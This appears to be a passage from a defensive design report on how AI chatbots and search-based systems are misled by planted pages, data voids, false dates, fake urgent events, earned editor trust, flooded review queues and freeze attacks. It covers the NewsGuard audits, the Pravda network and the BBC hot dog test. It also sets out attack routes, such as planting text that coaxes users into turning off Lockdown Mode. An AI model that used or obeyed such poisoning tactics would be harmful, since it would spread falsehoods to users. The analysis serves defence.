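In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media posts used screenshots from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 to claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), an audit by the news-rating company NewsGuard, reports that none of the flights in the screenshots had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. Six days after the claim first appeared, 6 of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact.

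A one-day wait would not have stopped this, and neither would a list of approved outlets, because *The Telegraph* and News.com.au had also published the claim. The claim could also have passed a rule requiring two reports, even though the story rested on one misreading of flight data. The best evidence against the claim was a denial from Cargolux, the airline in the screenshot.

A system could require a source with direct knowledge, such as the airline, but it would then be late with many true reports, since companies and officials often confirm them hours after journalists do. A designer could limit these delays by applying the rule only to claims that could do serious harm.

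### Did false answers rise as refusals fell?

NewsGuard regularly tests how chatbots handle false claims in the news. It chooses ten claims and puts each to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it (Dataconomy, *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses*, 2025). The figures below come from NewsGuard (2025), Talbot and Olson, and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

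| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | 11 | More than 28% | Not stated | Not stated |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots' refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 points and correct answers by 14. The chatbots also became less accurate when they did answer, with the false share of their answers rising from 26% to 35%.

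NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the increase to live web search, which let chatbots answer more questions but also exposed them to planted pages. This is plausible, but the audit can't separate the effect of search from other changes. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that AI companies had also updated their chatbots to decline fewer prompts, and NewsGuard tests new claims each time. Running one model on the same prompts with search on and off would be a much better test.

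The August 2024 pattern, with its refusals, does less harm than the August 2025 pattern if a false answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a refusal (31 divided by 17). This comparison leaves out most of the loss in freshness, because every claim in the audit is false and a chatbot that denied all recent news would get a perfect score. A designer who copies the method should add an equal number of true recent claims.

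The rates for individual chatbots are much less certain than the averages. In August 2025, they ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 17%, ChatGPT at 40% and Perplexity at 47%, according to TechBriefly (2025). Each chatbot gives only 30 answers, three for each of ten claims, so Claude's 10% is three false answers and Gemini's 17% is five. The Decoder reports that Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier. Its fall from 30 correct answers to about 16 is too large to be chance alone, though harder claims could explain part of it.

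Many users will never write prompts like a propagandist's, and NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it markets its data as a safeguard for AI models. Chatbots did better in a test with milder prompts, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and researchers asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them. AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the claim most of the time.

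Google objected that such queries are rare and that many "failed" answers gave useful context. NPR did count mixed answers as failures, but it had some reason to. For example, Meta AI presented one false story as a French magazine's report and didn't say the story was doubtful until the sixth paragraph.

NPR's narratives appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the researchers tested them in mid-July, so fact-checkers had already had time to respond to many of them. The result is encouraging about falsehoods that are weeks old, but it is much weaker evidence about the first few hours after a falsehood appears.

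### The BBC's hot dog test

In 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested whether one new page could change AI search answers. He published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website, praising his talent for it. ChatGPT and Google's AI then repeated the claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the trick took about 20 minutes and that Google's data showed almost no search interest in the subject, so his page had practically no competition.

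This was one journalist's test of a silly claim, so it doesn't show how often the method works. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* presents it as showing what a determined person or business could do. A company might get the same result by praising its own product on a page about an equally neglected subject.

A waiting period would do little here, because Germain owned the page, so nobody else could revert it, and hardly anyone was looking for it. An attacker could publish such a page a month early and wait for the period to pass.

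It would help more to check whether a claim comes from a single page whose owner benefits from it. The system could leave such claims out, but that would also remove a lot of true information, since a small shop's website may be the only source for its new opening hours. The system could instead name the source, which would not make its answers less current. "Germain's own website ranks him first" is accurate, and most readers would know how much to trust it.

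### The Pravda network dispute

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers. People call this *LLM grooming*, which means publishing falsehoods in bulk so that language models learn them in training or find them through search.

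The main evidence that it works is a March 2025 report by NewsGuard, which tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputes this. On 22 April 2025, its researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

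All 34 citations came in response to the ten most specific prompts. Five of those prompts were NewsGuard's, and the researchers based the other five on obscure Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no citations. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites mainly because nobody else has written about the subject.

They also object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as failures even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. The choice of prompts and the scoring could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. AI companies may also have fixed some answers in the weeks between the tests. UTS (2025) describes a later check in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested as false, but calls the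 check anecdotal.

The study has limits. Its 416 answers cover only 13 prompts, and a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites presented them as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives propaganda sites more credit than they deserve.

On this evidence, the network probably has little influence on answers to ordinary questions and some influence on answers to obscure ones. The word "grooming" makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because someone who publishes the only page about an invented event has deliberately exploited a void. The distinction still matters for choosing a defence, because restricting what a model retrieves could keep out falsehoods it would find through search but won't remove those already in its training data.

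Blocking the network's known sites removes almost no new information, since they publish nothing original. But Lawfare describes how another Russian operation, Storm-1516, spreads its stories across so many outlets that they turn up in ordinary search results. A list of blocked sites won't block those copies, so a designer also has to trace where a claim began.

### Old text with a new date

Someone who wants old or false text to look current can also change its date. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects models that rank search results. Seven models ranked 100 passages for each query, then ranked them again after the researchers added invented publication dates. The average date of the ten highest-ranked passages moved 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the collection of passages.

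Those figures probably overstate the effect. The researchers gave the oldest date to the top passage and the newest to the bottom one, so any reshuffling would make the top ten look newer. Ranking the passages again without dates would show how much of the change the dates caused.

Their other experiment is easier to interpret. Four models chose between pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated each model's preferred passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. The models reversed their choice 9% to 25% of the time. This experiment also lacked a control with the same date on both passages, and some pairs may have been so close that any added text would have changed the result. Still, a recent date probably helps a passage, more with some models than others. All seven models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

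In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the answers of newer models. For 144 questions about changing facts, they surrounded the correct documents with misleading ones. Some were old pages with new dates, and others were false versions of the correct documents. In one defence, the model first judged every document's relevance and reliability and discarded those it found irrelevant or unreliable.

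| What the model read | GPT-5.4-mini | With filter | GLM-4.7-Flash | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct documents only | 70.8% | – | 64.2% | – |
| Outdated documents added | 64.6% | 62.5% | 56.8% | 61.1% |
| Outdated and irrelevant ones added | 55.6% | 52.8% | 51.4% | 55.9% |
| Redated and false ones too | 43.1% | 57.6% | 34.8% | 19.8% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% | 28.6% | 18.9% |

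The filter recovered about half of GPT-5.4-mini's loss when the false documents had visible web addresses, but lowered its score by 2 to 3 points when there were no planted documents. It made GLM-4.7-Flash perform much worse under attack. Designers should test such a filter on the model they use, with and without planted text.

Hu and colleagues tested what the models relied on by swapping dates or web domains between correct and misleading documents without changing the text. Swapping the dates lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, and swapping the domains lowered it by 23.6. The misleading domains were obviously suspicious, such as totally-real-news.info, so more realistic ones might have a smaller effect. Even so, an attacker may gain more from a trusted domain than from a new date. On Wikipedia, a vandal's pending edit has the same domain as the reviewed text.

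A waiting period should date text from when the system or an archive first recorded it, which also protects against false dates. But if the software compares whole pages, it may treat a real update as old because only one number has changed, so it should compare sentences instead.

A system can also mislead its model through the collection dates it attaches to pages. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two revisions of a Wikipedia page, each labelled with the time of the revision and the date on which a system had supposedly collected it. The newer revision contained the answer. Accuracy was 38 to 51 points lower when the older revision's collection date matched the date in the question and the newer revision's was the following day than when the two collection dates were swapped.

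Five open-weight models showed this effect on 595 pages, and still showed it on another 128 pages when the prompt included an instruction to ignore collection dates. On those 128 pages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points. The effect can occur without an attacker, for example if a system fetches an old mirror of a page today and compares it with a newer copy that it stored yesterday.

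Software can avoid the problem by keeping collection dates out of the model's input and choosing the revision itself. Oh and colleagues warn that, for a question about a past date, choosing the latest revision from before that date can discard later corrections. If a user asks about Saturday's match, Saturday night's revision may contain a wrong score that somebody fixed on Sunday.

### Faking an event to switch off a safeguard

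If a system reads reviewed text by default but the newest text for urgent questions, attackers have a reason to make a subject look urgent. A burst of edits, a current-event notice or a sudden rise in questions could look like breaking news. The Altman hoax shows why a rise in questions is weak evidence of real news. People who see a shocking screenshot will ask whether it is true, which makes the subject look more urgent.

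The earlier comparison of urgency tests used ordinary error rates. The medium test gained 255 units per 100,000 questions if a poisoned answer counted as five times as bad as a stale one. An attacker who caused another 51 poisoned answers would cancel that gain. One fake event involving a famous person could easily prompt that many questions.

To make this harder, the urgency test can require a signal from outside the page, such as a report by a news organisation that the attacker doesn't control. In the Anna Berg example, that would delay the true news of her death by an hour. The system could also respond to an urgent question by searching established news sites instead of reading pending edits. It would then miss true edits that no outlet had reported yet, but a fake event would no longer cause it to read unreviewed text.

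People can make the same switch by hand, since OpenAI lets personal users turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat. An attacker could persuade someone to do this by planting text in a cached page that says the page is out of date and recommends live browsing. Staff training should cover this tactic, because the software will treat the switch as the user's own choice.

### Earning automatic approval

On a wiki with Flagged Revisions, an attacker can avoid review by becoming a trusted editor. German Wikipedia's requirements for this status include 300 revisions, which would take a month at ten harmless corrections a day. Once trusted, the attacker could make a false edit that counts as reviewed within seconds.

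Some attackers are patient enough to wait out a delay. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression program included in many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on the program for more than two years and become a maintainer before releasing the malicious versions. Freund found the backdoor about five weeks after the first malicious release, so a seven-day cooldown would not have been enough.

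The hoaxer on Chinese Wikipedia was just as patient, though the fake articles were aimed at human readers.

A designer can treat automatic approval as weaker than approval by another person. For deaths, crimes and medical claims, the system could use a change only if a trusted editor other than its author has approved it, or if its author is a trusted editor and it has survived for an hour. With an hour's wait, a fact that changes once a day would be out of date about 4% of the time, and one that changes once a year about 0.01% of the time. The wait therefore makes little difference to freshness except during fast-moving events. Neither the wait nor a second reviewer will reliably stop a plausible falsehood.

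When administrators block a trusted account for deception, the system should also stop using that account's earlier edits until somebody checks them. This will temporarily remove some good text, but such blocks should be rare.

### Flooding the queue

An attacker who can't get text approved can still overload the reviewers. Suppose people submit 1,000 edits a day to a wiki whose reviewers can handle 1,200, and an attacker adds 500 a day for four days. The backlog grows by 300 a day to 1,200 edits, so a new edit waits a full day if reviewers take them in order. After the attack stops, the reviewers can clear only 200 edits from the backlog each day, so they need six more days to catch up.

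Editions that are already behind are the easiest to slow down, because a queue with less spare capacity takes much longer to recover. With 1,150 ordinary edits a day instead of 1,000, the same attack creates a backlog of 1,800, which takes 36 days to clear.

The documented case involves fact-checkers, not wiki reviewers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* mentions Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that flooded analysts with requests to debunk stories. Wiki reviewers would be harder to overwhelm with obvious junk, because they can revert it quickly and administrators can block the accounts. Plausible edits would take longer to check, but also longer to write.

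To hold up a single article, an attacker doesn't need a flood, since one pending edit can block later ones.

The AI system can watch for a sudden rise in review lag and change its rule in response. Switching to the newest text would restore freshness, but it would also reward the attacker by exposing the system to unreviewed edits. It would be safer to switch to changes that have survived a waiting period, or to check important facts against other sources. A six-hour wait, for example, would delay good edits less than a review lag of a day, and much less than a lag of a month.

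### Freeze attacks

A *freeze attack* keeps a computer from detecting new software updates. The computer regularly requests a list of the latest versions from a server, but an attacker who controls the connection keeps sending an old list. The list is genuine and has the developer's valid digital signature, so the computer accepts it as current and keeps running a program with a known flaw.

The usual defence is an expiry date. In The Update Framework, a widely used design for secure updates, the server regularly signs a short statement that identifies the current list and soon expires. If a computer can't get a new statement before the last one expires, it can detect that its information may be old, but not what it has missed.

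An approved wiki page has the same weakness as the signed list. The approval shows that the wiki once accepted the text, but it never expires. Suppose the reviewed article about a heart tablet gives a dose that is too high, and a newcomer has corrected it. Until somebody reviews the correction, a system that reads only approved text will repeat the dangerous dose. Anyone who wants the error to stay can try to delay the review, without adding any false text. The exception that applies reverts immediately doesn't help if the error has been there from the start, because correcting it requires new text.

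A designer can borrow the idea of an expiry date by having the system record the time whenever it checks a page and finds no pending edit. If an edit then stays pending longer than a set limit, the system treats the reviewed text as possibly out of date. Under this rule, a page that nobody has tried to change for a year doesn't expire, but one whose correction has waited two days might.

Based on German Wikipedia's published waiting times, which may be old, 5% to 10% of edits by logged-out users would still be awaiting review after a one-day limit. When that happens, the system should look for another source or warn the user that someone has proposed a change. If it automatically read the newest revision instead, an attacker could get unreviewed text into answers by leaving it in the queue until the limit passed. This rule will lead to extra searches and warnings, some of them over minor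 changes such as punctuation.

Cached search is harder to protect because the system may not know when the vendor stored a page. A customer should ask what the vendor does with a stored copy if the site later blocks the vendor's crawler. If the copy stays in use, a site owner who prefers the old text could block the crawler to prevent it from being replaced.

### What each route costs an attacker

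The times and chances of detection below are rough judgements, apart from the 20 minutes in the BBC test. The last two columns separate what people have measured or documented from what is only argued.

| Route | Time | Accounts or sites | Chance of detection | Measured or documented | Argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page planted in a data void | Minutes | One site | Low until people search for the subject | The BBC test; chatbots' answers to false claims | How often it works in the first hours |
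| False date | Minutes | One site | Low, unless the system keeps older copies | Effects on models in experiments | How often attackers use it against AI systems |
| Fake event | Hours | Probably several accounts or sites | High, because it has to attract attention | The Altman hoax reached Google's results | That it would switch a system to unreviewed text |
| Earned approval | Weeks to years | One established account, lost if exposed | Low before the harmful edit | German Wikipedia's thresholds; the xz Utils backdoor | Its use to mislead an AI system |
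| Flooded queue | Days | Many accounts | High | Operation Overload's requests to analysts | The effect on a wiki's review lag |
| Freeze | As long as the correction waits | None if the error already exists; one to prolong the wait | Low, because the approved text is genuine | Long review lags; harm from outdated documents | Deliberate use on a wiki |

Planting a page on a site the attacker owns is the easiest attack for which there is direct evidence of success. Reviewing Wikipedia edits does nothing to stop it, so a designer whose system searches the whole web should deal with single-source claims before putting much work into rules for wiki revisions.

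Earning approval takes far more work, but it becomes more valuable when AI systems rely on reviewed text. A dishonest editor could then mislead people who ask an AI system and never open the page, as well as the wiki's readers.
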